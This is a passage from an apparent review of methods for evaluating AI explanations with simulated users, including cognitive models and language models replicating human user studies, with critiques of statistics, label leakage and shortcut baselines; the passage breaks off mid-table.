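The products add up to 0.103, which rounds to 0.1. If the tree has learned to answer "healthy" when the sum is above zero, the unlimited version answers "healthy", as the explanation implies. The two attributions with the largest absolute values are for glow and antenna length. Their products add up to −0.28, which rounds to −0.3, so the limited version answers "sick" under the same rule.

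A sparse explanation of the same case would keep only the −1 for glow and the 0.5 for hearing. Both versions would then get −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and answer "healthy". The model uses only one feature at a time, so its sparse explanations are perfectly faithful. To create a faithful explanation that wasn't sparse, the researchers added attributions whose effects roughly cancel out, like the −0.117 and 0.12 here. The limited user counts only one of them.

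### From 18 simulated conditions to 156 people

Nofshin and colleagues ran the simulation on three tasks, three models and two versions of the user, for a total of 18 conditions. The tasks were forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and a task called forbidden features, in which the user decides whether the model relied on a feature it isn't legally allowed to use. Each condition had 500 test cases, and ten of the conditions showed a clear difference between explanations.

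The researchers chose four of those ten for the user study. In the simulation, faithful explanations were best for detecting forbidden features, and robust ones were best for counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations were equally good for the unlimited user, but sparse ones were better for the limited user. The researchers gave some participants a countdown timer to imitate the limited user.

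They recruited 287 people on Prolific, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each of the four conditions had a separate group for each of four kinds of explanation, and the median group had 10 people. Using aliens in the task kept prior knowledge from influencing the answers, and the explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher" so that opinions about AI wouldn't influence them. Participants studied ten examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy and answered 30 new questions.

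The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Of these, 7 were statistically significant among all participants, and 13 were significant when Nofshin and colleagues kept only the better-scoring half of each group. They found no case in which people did better with the explanation that had been worse for the simulated user, but their significance tests were one-sided and could not have established such a reversal.

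The prediction held best for forbidden features, where faithful explanations beat the other three kinds among all participants. People also outscored the simulated user on this task. They checked whether the forbidden feature's attribution was exactly zero, while the tree used a cut-off that separated its ten examples but was too high for some test cases.

### How much the agreement proves

A third of the test questions were cases that the simulated user had answered correctly with the explanation that suited it best. Nofshin and colleagues call these "the instances most likely to show the effect". As a precaution, they added ten cases that the simulated user had got wrong with that explanation and ten on which all the explanations performed the same. This mix makes an effect easier to detect with few participants, but it isn't a random sample of the 500 cases, so the study can't show how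 large the benefit would be in ordinary use.

The researchers also didn't test people in any of the eight conditions where the simulated user showed no clear difference, so the study can't show how often screening would discard a good explanation.

The 13 out of 17 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers selected the top half by the same scores they were comparing. Suppose half of the people given explanation A get 30 questions right and the other half get 15, while everyone given explanation B gets 22. The overall averages are almost equal, at 22.5 and 22, but the top halves average 30 and 22. Something like this may have happened, because scores in one condition clustered around 30 and 15. Removing the low scorers also makes each group look more uniform than a new sample would be, which exaggerates statistical significance. The top half of those who passed the checks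 is about 78 people, or 27 percent of everyone recruited, and a bank can't know in advance which of its officers would be among them.

Some of the 10 predictions that weren't confirmed among all participants may still be right, because groups of about ten people are too small to detect modest differences. Nofshin and colleagues also ran the simulation first and then tested new people, which is a harder test than explaining results they already had. They built the simulated user from their own assumptions about people, without using any data from them.

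The study provides less evidence on whether the human limits made the simulation better. Replacing the tree with a small neural network mostly left the ranking of explanations unchanged, so restricting the tree to two questions seems to have made little difference. Shortening the sum did change a prediction, making sparse explanations better than faithful ones in the simulation. The paper's results table shows no statistically clear difference between the two among all participants under time pressure. The text reports that sparse explanations were better, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to all participants or only the top half.

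Even the limited user may be too good at arithmetic, because it doesn't have to compute the sum itself. Only 15 of the 156 participants described multiplying the measurements by the attributions and adding the results, although roughly half of them did forward simulation. Others made up rules from the examples, such as an ideal range for an alien's glow, or said they had no strategy.

In counterfactual simulation, the prediction may have been right for an unexpected reason. Nofshin and colleagues thought robust explanations would help because they describe the model's overall trend, but participants given them often ignored them and worked out from the examples which measurements raised the risk score. The simulated user probably couldn't use them either. According to the paper, the simulated user's inputs for this task were the case, the proposed change, the attributions and the old output.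 Robust attributions are identical in every case, and a tree can't split on a value that never changes. However, the simulated user did better with robust explanations than with sparse and robust ones, which this reading doesn't explain because both are constant. The study also had no group without explanations for comparison.

### Predicting how people read a heat map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, model how an explanation changes a person's mind. Their participants saw a photograph and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given it. Some also saw a saliency map, which is a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the classifier. According to the theory, people first assume that the classifier sees what they see. They then compare the map with the regions that they would have pointed to themselves to justify each label. In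 symbols:

P(label | map) ∝ P(label without map) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity term compares the saliency map with the regions that people mark for that label, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts against the label. Suppose that 70 percent of people without a map expect the classifier to say "toaster" and 30 percent expect "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions marked for "toaster" and 0.8 to those marked for "quill". With λ = 3, "toaster" gets a weight of 0.7 × exp(−2.4) = 0.064 and "quill" gets 0.3 × exp(−0.6) = 0.165. The model therefore predicts that 72 percent of people who see the map will answer "quill".

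These inputs require a lot of human data. Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. A group of 41 people guessed the labels without maps, 46 guessed with maps, and another 137 marked the regions they considered important for one of the two labels. The researchers then chose the λ that best fitted the group with maps.

Without maps, people expected the correct label 73 percent of the time, as they would if they assumed the classifier sees what they do. Maps improved their guesses by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and made them slightly worse when it was right. The model reproduced both effects without being given information about when the classifier was wrong. Across the photographs, Spearman's rho between the predicted and actual accuracy of people's guesses was 0.86. This is far better agreement than in the fraud study, but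 Yang and colleagues hadn't preregistered this analysis.

Some of this agreement must come from the group without maps, because people's first impression of a photograph influences their answer whether or not they see a map. Yang and colleagues also predicted the answers from first impressions alone, and their full model had a significantly smaller error. They don't give a rho for those predictions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.86 depends on the maps.

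They also fitted the model to 88 photographs at a time and tested it on the one left out. This shows that λ carries over to a new photograph, provided other people have already guessed its label and marked its regions. It doesn't test the model on new people, because the 88 photographs include answers from the same 46 participants. The model predicts only the average answer for each photograph, so it can't identify which people a map would mislead.

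Still, the approach could save work for a researcher comparing many saliency methods. The guesses made without maps and the marked regions don't depend on the saliency method, so the researcher could collect them once and reuse them for every method on the same photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest using the theory to pick promising explanations for later experiments, but they tested it with only one method.

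### Remembering examples and choosing a strategy

Brian Lim, who also worked on XAIsim2real, later helped develop a simulated user based on how people say they reason. For *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Without explanations, the students looked for a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. With signed attributions, they all ended up adding the bars for each label and choosing the label with the larger total.

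Other students saw importance scores that didn't show which label a feature supported. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important features. Others guessed from experience which label each feature supported and then added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. One student gave up on the scores because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

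CoAX turns each strategy into a small program built on the same model of memory. The simulated user stores examples and predicts the label of a new case from those it can recall. Each remembered example gets the weight:

weight = exp(−α × distance + A), where A = −λ × ln(time since the example)

Distance measures how different the example is from the new case, α sets how much that difference matters, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If A falls below a threshold ρ, the simulated user can't recall the example. The probability of a label is the total weight of the recalled examples with that label, divided by the total weight of all recalled examples.

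Suppose a simulated loan officer with α = 1 and λ = 0.5 remembers two applicants when Maria's file arrives. The model refused one, at a distance of 0.5 from Maria, nine time steps ago, and approved the other, at a distance of 1, one step ago. The refused applicant has a weight of exp(−0.5) / √9 = 0.20, and the approved applicant has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.37. The officer predicts approval with a probability of 65 percent, even though the refused applicant is more like Maria. If ρ is −1, the officer can't recall the refused applicant, whose A is −1.1, and predicts approval with certainty.

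The strategies determine which features of an example go into this calculation. A simulated user without explanations keeps the few features whose averages differ most between the two labels, relative to how much each feature varies. One that follows importance scores keeps the highest-scoring features in each example, so its selection changes from example to example.

The interviews suggest that the fixed limit in XAIsim2real is too simple. Students often looked only at the largest bars, but when the total was close to zero they considered the smaller ones too. The alien with a total of 0.103 may be such a case. The students also had an easier task because they only added up bars, while the people diagnosing aliens first had to multiply each measurement by its attribution. The number of attributions a person can handle probably depends on the interface as well as the person.

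Rawshan and colleagues then collected decisions from a larger study and fitted their programs to them. They report that the fitted programs matched people's decisions better than ordinary machine learning models did. But a close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions for new participants. The researcher can adjust the rate of forgetting, the recall threshold, the importance of distance and the number of features, and some combination may match one person's recorded answers without predicting how the next person will reason. To test the predictions, the researcher has to fit the programs to some participants and predict the answers of others. The researcher also has to know how common each strategy is among the people who will use the explanation, because bank staff may not reason like undergraduates.

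Rawshan and colleagues use the fitted model to run virtual experiments that would be expensive with people, and describe the results as hypotheses. This is similar to piloting a study with simulated users, but the model also shows which reasoning step goes wrong. The bank could keep past cases on the screen if simulated officers fail because they forget examples, or change the chart if they fail because they ignore the sign of an attribution.

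*Rules or Weights?* (2026), also from Lim's group, proposes a related model of why people switch strategies. It compares rule-based explanations with weight-based ones, and assumes that people balance the mental effort of using an explanation against the better decisions it might bring. On this view, ignoring small bars is sensible when the large ones already determine the answer, and adding them up becomes worthwhile when the total is close. To predict which strategy someone will choose, a researcher has to estimate how much effort each mental step takes, which requires data from people.

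## Can a language model take the participant's place?

CoAX needs a separate program for each strategy that people use, and someone has to discover the strategies first. A language model can skip this work because it can read the same instructions, examples and explanations as a participant. It has also learned from human writing, so its answers may reflect some human habits of judgement. Researchers test this by repeating published user studies with language models and checking whether the results match.

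### From study materials to a prompt

To create a simulated loan officer, the researcher writes everything a real one would see into a prompt, the text that a language model responds to. The researcher might first tell the language model that it is a loan officer taking part in a study, then list five past applicants with the loan model's decisions, followed by Maria's file and her attributions of −4, −12 and +2. Finally, the researcher would ask whether the loan model would approve Maria if she cut her debt payments to 30 percent. The answer would be in a fixed format so that a short script can pick it out and score it against the key, as it would a person's answer. For the arm without explanations, the researcher deletes the attributions and changes nothing else.

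A language model draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The researcher therefore collects many responses for each arm and compares the averages. If 70 of 100 responses are right with the attributions and 55 without them, the explanation has a simulated gain of 15 percentage points. But all the responses come from one model, while a hundred loan officers would differ in experience and patience. Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated sampling captures the variability of the model's output but doesn't establish that the model has reproduced the differences between people.

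Language models are attractive as simulated participants because they make it easier to collect responses at scale. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) puts the cost of one user study with 173 participants at about $4,000. For the main analysis of their benchmark, Kenny and colleagues collected roughly 4,300 responses from most of the models they tested, without recruiting anyone.

A text prompt also leaves out how an explanation looks and how a person can interact with it. On a bar chart, the bar for Maria's −12 is three times as long as the bar for her −4, and an officer will probably look at it first. In a text prompt, they are two numbers in a list. Some language models accept images, so the researcher can send a screenshot instead, but the model can't hover over a bar in a screenshot to see more detail or click through to another page.

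### One study and seven models

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a 2 × 2 design that varied the familiarity of the task and the type of explanation. Some participants judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, which was the familiar task, and others judged whether an unknown chemical was safe. The explanations were either counterfactual or causal, and a causal explanation gave the reason for an app's output. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases. They then predicted the app's output in 16 new cases without explanations and rated their confidence in those predictions.

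Each of the three measures (helpfulness, accuracy and confidence) gives three results: the effect of familiarity, the effect of explanation type, and whether one effect depends on the other. The best of the seven language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the nine results from people. Qwen 2 72B matched all three accuracy results but only three of the other six. All the models did worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that a language model's response represents the most probable answer, not how certain the model is. Larger models didn't consistently match people better. The larger version of Qwen 2 did much better than the smaller one, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better than the 70-billion version.

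The researchers also tested the simulated user with and without memory. In the version with memory, each prompt included the whole conversation so far, since people also learn from earlier cases. In the other, the model started afresh with each question and couldn't learn from the first 16 cases, so the researchers added them to the later prompts as worked examples. They also kept each confidence question together with its prediction, because otherwise the model would have been rating its confidence in an answer it had never seen. Models with memory generally agreed better with people, but their results varied more.

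Averaging several runs into one simulated participant improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. This improvement is useful but calls for some caution, because averaging removes variation, and researchers running a real user study have to detect effects despite the variation between people.

Six out of nine is a modest result, especially because it is the best score among seven models on a single study. GPT-4o mini's answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also warn that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

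### Five studies and fourteen models

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them newer, on adaptations of five user studies, each about a different purpose an explanation might serve. They measured rank agreement with Spearman's rho, so a simulated user that is much more accurate than people can still get a perfect 1 if it ranks the explanations in the same order as people do.

The model-improvement test comes from Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*. They gave 70 healthcare workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes by changing its training data. The participants could drop features, exclude patients outside chosen limits or apply automatic corrections, and then retrain the model. Each participant had one of three dashboards:

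- The data-centric dashboard showed how each feature was distributed, pointed out suspicious values and rated the overall quality of the data.
- The model-centric dashboard listed the most important features and the main decision rules.
- The hybrid dashboard contained everything from both.

People who used the hybrid dashboard ended up with significantly more accurate models than either other group. They also reported a heavier workload and spent longer hovering over the explanations.

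In the adaptation, the researchers told the language model in a prompt that it was a medical professional and had five attempts. They replaced the data-centric dashboard with a list of statistics and a still image of the distributions, and the model-centric one with a list of importance scores and rules. The language model proposed which features to keep and which limits to set, and the researchers' code retrained the diabetes model and reported the new accuracy. This version left out the automatic corrections. Bhattacharya and colleagues' system also recalculated its explanations after each change, whereas the data summaries in the prompt stayed the same throughout. It is also hard to say what would correspond, for a language model, to the workload people felt with the hybrid dashboard.

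For the teaching test, Kenny and colleagues used a study by Warren, Byrne and Keane in which people learned to judge whether someone was over the alcohol limit. The group that learned from counterfactual explanations later got 63.6 percent of new cases right, compared with 61.4 percent for causal explanations and 59.0 percent for no explanations. Language models probably know the formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers invented a new rule with five unnamed features. One training case had the values

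(1, 0, 2.63, 2.69, 0.80) → 0

The causal prompt added that the output was 0 partly because the third feature was 2.63. The counterfactual prompt instead added a second case, in which raising the third feature to 3.17 also raised the fifth slightly, to 0.82, and the output changed to 1. It contained ten labelled cases, twice as many as each of the other two prompts. Each language model answered 300 questions per condition. This setup prevents the model from recalling a formula, but it also means that the human ranking comes from people learning about a different subject, where everyday knowledge helps.

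The reliance test measures whether explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. They first worked alone and then saw a model's prediction for the same cases, with either a LIME explanation or the two most similar people from the training data. The model was right in only 10 of the 16 cases. On the income task, people got 61.1 percent right alone, 60.6 percent with LIME and 71.1 percent with similar examples. On the biographies, the corresponding figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 percent.

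Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to think aloud, and their comments show how much the interface mattered. LIME's explanation of a biography coloured the influential words red or blue, and one participant would "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. The similar examples appeared separately, so people could read the biography first and form their own opinion. When the model was wrong, LIME made people less accurate than they had been alone, but the examples didn't. The adaptation presented LIME's explanation as a list of features or words with their weights. A list doesn't draw attention away from the rest of the biography, so if the language models also did badly with LIME, it was probably for a different reason.

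The recourse test concerns advice for people like Maria whom a bank has turned down. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked 362 people about suggested changes that would get their application approved. Kenny and colleagues couldn't obtain the original materials, so they generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in a German credit dataset. Each language model imagined being the applicant and rated from 1 to 7 whether it would carry out the plan. The researchers then compared the ratings with the size of the change:

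distance = sum of (change in each number ÷ its standard deviation) + number of categories changed

If loan amounts have a standard deviation of 2,800 marks, a plan that cuts the loan by 1,400 marks and moves the applicant into a higher savings band has a distance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A related paper, *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to label which changes take people more effort. Its best measure of effort worked well only with these labels.

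The last test is about engagement and comes from a 2000 study by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl. They showed people a film recommendation with one of 21 explanations and asked them to rate how likely they were to see the film, from 1 to 7. The original materials are lost, so Kenny and colleagues used only the six conditions that the paper describes in enough detail, including one with no explanation. They replaced the film's title with a placeholder and put the explanations into words, turning a table of similar users' ratings into a text description of a histogram. To check whether GPT-4o had memorized the original results, they also asked it directly for the average ratings. Its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21), which makes it less likely that the model was reproducing memorized results.

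| Test | Conditions compared | Average rank agreement | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Teaching | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Reliance (income only) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Model improvement | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Recourse | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The average score across all five tests and 14 models was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, 0.31. Newer or more expensive models weren't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human ranking exactly on teaching and reliance but scored −0.50 on model improvement. Its overall score was 0.61, slightly below the 0.63 of the much older GPT-4o mini.

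### How much an average of 0.65 proves

Three of the five tests compare only three conditions, and three things can be put in only six orders. If d is the difference between a condition's position in the human ranking and in the simulated one, Spearman's rho for three untied conditions is

rho = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 4

Of the six possible orders, the one that matches people's scores 1, the two that swap neighbouring conditions score 0.5, two others score −0.5, and the reverse order scores −1. A simulated user that ranked the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half the time and match people perfectly one time in six. In the reliance test, nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, which any one of them could easily have got by chance.

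It is harder to attribute all 14 models' scores of at least 0.5 to luck. If the models were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 16,384. But they learned from overlapping collections of text and answered similar prompts, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. The engagement test is more informative because it has six conditions. A random order would score 0.83 or higher only about 3 percent of the time, and four of the models scored that high. However, much of the ranking is easy, because people gave the least popular explanation an average of 3.94, while the other five conditions averaged between 4.93 and 5.25. A model that identified only the worst explanation and guessed the order of the rest would score about 0.43 on average.

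The human rankings are uncertain too. Kenny and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each score by resampling the language model's responses, but they keep the human ranking fixed. On the income task, people did only half a percentage point better alone than with LIME, and the standard errors were 2.9 and 4.2 points. Another 13 participants could easily have reversed that order. A language model that put the similar examples first and LIME second would then have scored 1 instead of 0.5 for the same answers.

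The benchmark also treats the difference between the data-centric and model-centric dashboard groups as settled, although it wasn't statistically clear (p = 0.102). Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25 percent of the 25 people in the data-centric group improved the model, as did 40 percent of the 27 in the model-centric group, but neither percentage gives a whole number of people. Both do if the group sizes are swapped (16 of 27 and 10 of 25), so either the sizes or the percentages are probably mislabelled.

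The human data support the winner in each of these two tests more strongly than the rest of the ranking. The hybrid dashboard clearly beat both others, and similar examples probably beat the alternatives on the income task, although even that result was only marginally significant. A simulated user that ranked the options at random would pick the right winner one time in three.

On this stricter reading, the −0.50 that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored on model improvement looks worse, because the only two orders that give this score both put the model-centric dashboard above the hybrid one, reversing the clearest difference in the human data. But the scores' confidence intervals run from −1 to about 0.5, so another set of runs might not repeat the reversal.

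This test's scoring may be partly to blame. Each language model's result is its best accuracy in five attempts, all measured on the same 116 patients, so each patient changes the accuracy by almost 0.9 percentage points. Kenny and colleagues examined the fourth attempt in 420 runs and found that it set a new best in only 40, including 19 where it did so by a single patient. About a fifth of the responses also contradicted numbers, rules or settings in the prompt, according to a language model that reviewed them.

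The recourse score measures how consistently a language model's willingness falls as the distance grows, and a steeper ranking counts as better. It doesn't measure agreement with people. Tominaga and colleagues found that people's willingness was highest for the smallest changes and constant for all larger ones, so a model that scores below Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the top score of 0.76, may be more like the people in Tominaga's study. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that they don't compare against matched human ratings, but they give recourse a fifth of the weight in the overall score. Without recourse, the average would be about 0.68, so including it doesn't inflate the result.

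They also left two results out of the main analysis after collecting them. One used a simpler measure of distance that counts how many features change, and the other was the biography half of the reliance test. In the biography test, the language models guessed professions so well without explanations that the explanations could add little. That is a sensible reason to distrust the test, but leaving it out also removes a case in which language models weren't usable as simulated users. A researcher with a new task may not notice the same problem without checking how well the models do without explanations.

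Even so, the agreement does not look accidental. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more of the models ordered the two conditions as people did when the difference between people's average results was larger. One would expect this if the models' results reflected something real about the explanations, and if some of their apparent mistakes came from human results too close together to order reliably.

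### Evidence from other experiments

Psychologists and social scientists have run much larger tests of language models as participants. In 2024, Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which one effect depends on another. They also produced a significant effect in about 72 percent of the cases where the original study had found none. If a bank screened explanations with simulated users, a later user study would catch the useless ones that passed, but without that study the bank would adopt them.

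In the same year, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported stronger results when they used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was just as high for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have memorised. But most survey experiments measure how people react to a short text. Studies of explanations often measure whether people can learn from examples, combine numbers and keep paying attention. Language models differ from people much more in these abilities than in their opinions.

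Predicting an average effect is also easier than predicting how answers are spread across a population. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu, Baumann and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well language models predict that spread on 20 datasets of human responses. The best model scored about 41, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human distribution and 0 is the score for spreading answers evenly over all the options. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant improved its predictions on questions where most people agreed and made them worse where people were divided.

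Telling the model whom to imitate doesn't reliably fix this. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, also in 2025, compared language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models answered as a member of a group, their answers often resembled what outsiders say about that group more than what its members say about themselves. The answers also varied less than those of real members. A researcher who asks a language model to answer as an elderly customer or an inexperienced loan officer may therefore get stereotyped answers that vary too little.

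An average result can hide the harm an explanation does to some people. Suppose that an attribution chart helps most loan officers but leads one in ten to approve bad loans because they read the bars backwards. A simulated user could rank the chart correctly without revealing this problem to the bank. The prompts in Kenny and colleagues' benchmark aren't designed to represent such differences. In the reliance test, for example, every response comes from the same imaginary participant with "some technical machine learning knowledge".

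Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to user testing. They warn that researchers who treat agreement between models as a substitute for human evidence could favour explanations that work for models but fail the people affected. They recommend including a condition without explanations, trying several families of language models, and being especially careful with text classification. They also advise using the method mainly to compare clearly different kinds of explanation, where they expect large differences in people's results. This advice is reasonable, but it makes the method less useful to a bank choosing between three settings of SHAP, where the differences are likely to be small and a user study would need the most participants.

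## When does a simulated user succeed without using the explanation?

Kenny and colleagues' biography test suggests that a simulated user can score as well by ignoring the explanation as by using it. *ConSim* is the best-documented case. A 2026 replication led by Antonin Poché, also the lead author of *ConSim*, found two ways to score well without learning anything about the explained model.

### How ConSim tests a concept explanation

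ConSim evaluates concept explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. A concept method finds recurring patterns in the classifier's internal activity, describes each pattern by the words that activate it most, and estimates how much it counts for or against each occupation. For example, a pattern activated most by "attorney", "lawyers" and "counsel" would count in favour of the occupation "attorney".

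The simulated user is a language model. It first reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each occupation. It then studies 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies. Its score is the share of predictions that match. As in Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, the new biographies come without explanations, and the researchers balance cases that the classifier gets right and wrong. In this study, they balance them across all 40 biographies.

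The researchers ran more than 23,000 prompts through GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each text by only adding patterns together, ranked first among the five concept methods. Sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that use only a few patterns at a time, tied for second with another method. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, two standard ways of compressing data, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank the methods this way.

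In these results, explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained the real class names. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. To make this harder, they had also run tests with anonymised class names, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon", and explanations clearly helped in those tests.

### Predicting a classifier it has never seen

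*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the September 2026 replication, used four newer but fairly small language models and six datasets. It broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking and added feature attributions and free-text rationales to the explanations tested. One of its baselines shows the simulated user only the task description and the class names, with no examples, classifier outputs or explanations. The simulated user still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

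Suppose the classifier is right about 10 of the 20 test biographies and wrong about the other 10. A simulated user that always gives the true occupation matches it 10 times and scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 means 14 matches, and at most 10 of those can come from biographies the classifier got right. The simulated user must therefore have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 4 of the other 10. In general,

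score = ½ × (share matched where the classifier is right) + ½ × (share matched where it is wrong)

Even if the simulated user matches all of the classifier's correct outputs, it needs to match at least (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent, of the classifier's errors to score 0.7. If it matches only 90 percent of the correct outputs, it has to match 50 percent of the errors.

A simulated user can predict the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, probably because the same texts mislead both. For example, both mistake a surgeon for a physician when the biography is mostly about seeing patients in a clinic. Balancing the test items prevents a simulated user from succeeding by knowing the right answers, but not by making mistakes similar to the classifier's.

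On film reviews, by contrast, all four language models judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Without examples or explanations, they gave the review's true label more than 90 percent of the time, but across all the prompts they matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time.

### What explanations added

The replication compared each explanation with a matching prompt that lacked it. The three concept prompts showed the concepts alone, with examples, or with examples and the concepts behind each example. The table shows which differences were statistically clear.

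| Simulated user | Concepts | Attributions (LIME) | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three prompts | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two of three | Worse | Worse |

Even the clear improvements were small. Concepts generally raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three points out of 100, though this varied a lot between datasets. Llama scored highest with examples and no explanation. The researchers suggest that this may be because Llama is the weakest of the four models, but a researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations lower scores.

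They propose a shortcut hypothesis, that the simulated user predicts mainly from what it already knows about the task and that explanations change its predictions only slightly. Several other results fit this hypothesis. On average, two prompts produced the same prediction 77 to 90 percent of the time. Qwen generally scored lower when told to reproduce the classifier's output even if it disagreed. The quality of the concepts also seemed to matter little. For dentists, the sparse autoencoder displayed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while singular value decomposition displayed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Both methods scored 0.712 on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

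Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the classifier must distinguish similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. The language models did worse there without explanations, so they had more room to improve. This result also fits the hypothesis, because prior knowledge helps less when the categories are hard to tell apart.

The paper leaves open the possibility that language models sometimes use explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the models didn't already know, and each kind may have failed for its own reasons. The researchers tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, on datasets that the models had probably seen in training. Larger models may make better use of explanations.

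The small gains still make it hard to screen explanation methods. With real class names, the sparse autoencoder beat the other concept methods by only 0.013 to 0.018. Ten attribution methods were even closer together, with LIME first by 0.001 to 0.004. None of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically clear, so this test would not help someone choose between LIME and SHAP.

### When Class_0 means surgeon

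Anonymising the classes is supposed to stop the simulated user from relying on prior knowledge. Suppose the options are Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, and a biography describes someone who replaces knees. The simulated user can infer that this person is a surgeon but not which option means "surgeon", so without examples or explanations it has a one in three chance of choosing correctly.

Suppose an explanation lists "surgeon" as the only concept for Class_0. The simulated user can answer Class_0 when a biography seems to describe a surgeon, and it will match the classifier whenever the two would have chosen the same occupation anyway. But the explanation doesn't show how the classifier recognises surgeons, such as whether it mistakes them for physicians whenever their biographies mention a clinic.

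The replication turned this idea into a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. With real class names, its average score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002. With anonymised names, it scored higher than every real concept method, 0.022 above the sparse autoencoder, the next-best method, and 0.138 above no explanation.

These figures imply that the sparse autoencoder beat the no-explanation baseline by about 0.116. Much of that gain may also come from label leakage, since "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify a class almost as well as its name does. Removing class names from the explanations would not be enough to prevent this leakage. ConSim's methods clearly beat the baseline only in the anonymised tests, so the original ranking may also partly reflect how well each method reveals the hidden names.

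The replication recommends including a baseline like classes-as-concepts in every anonymised test. If an explanation doesn't score higher than the class name alone, its score is poor evidence that it describes the explained model. The paper also recommends using several language models, reporting results separately for each, and repeating the tests enough to report both effect size and statistical significance. The tasks should be new or difficult, so that language models can't solve them from memory.

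Another recommendation is to include more of the explained model's errors in the test. If 80 percent of the test items are errors, a simulated user that always gives the true answer scores only 0.2. One that makes the same error as the model on 40 percent of those items scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.7 in the balanced test. This lowers the shortcut's score, but the test is then a weaker measure of performance on ordinary cases, which are most of what a loan officer sees.

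### Adjusting for leakage

Researchers studied label leakage before they used large language models as simulated users. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined free-text rationales, which often restate the output. For example, "The bank refused Maria because she did not qualify for a loan" lets anyone predict the bank's decision without mentioning her debt.

Their simulated user was T5, a small language model that they trained to predict the explained model's outputs. It predicts each output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

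gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a simulated loan officer reads rationales for 100 decisions:

| Rationales | Number | Right with file and rationale | Right with file alone | Gain |
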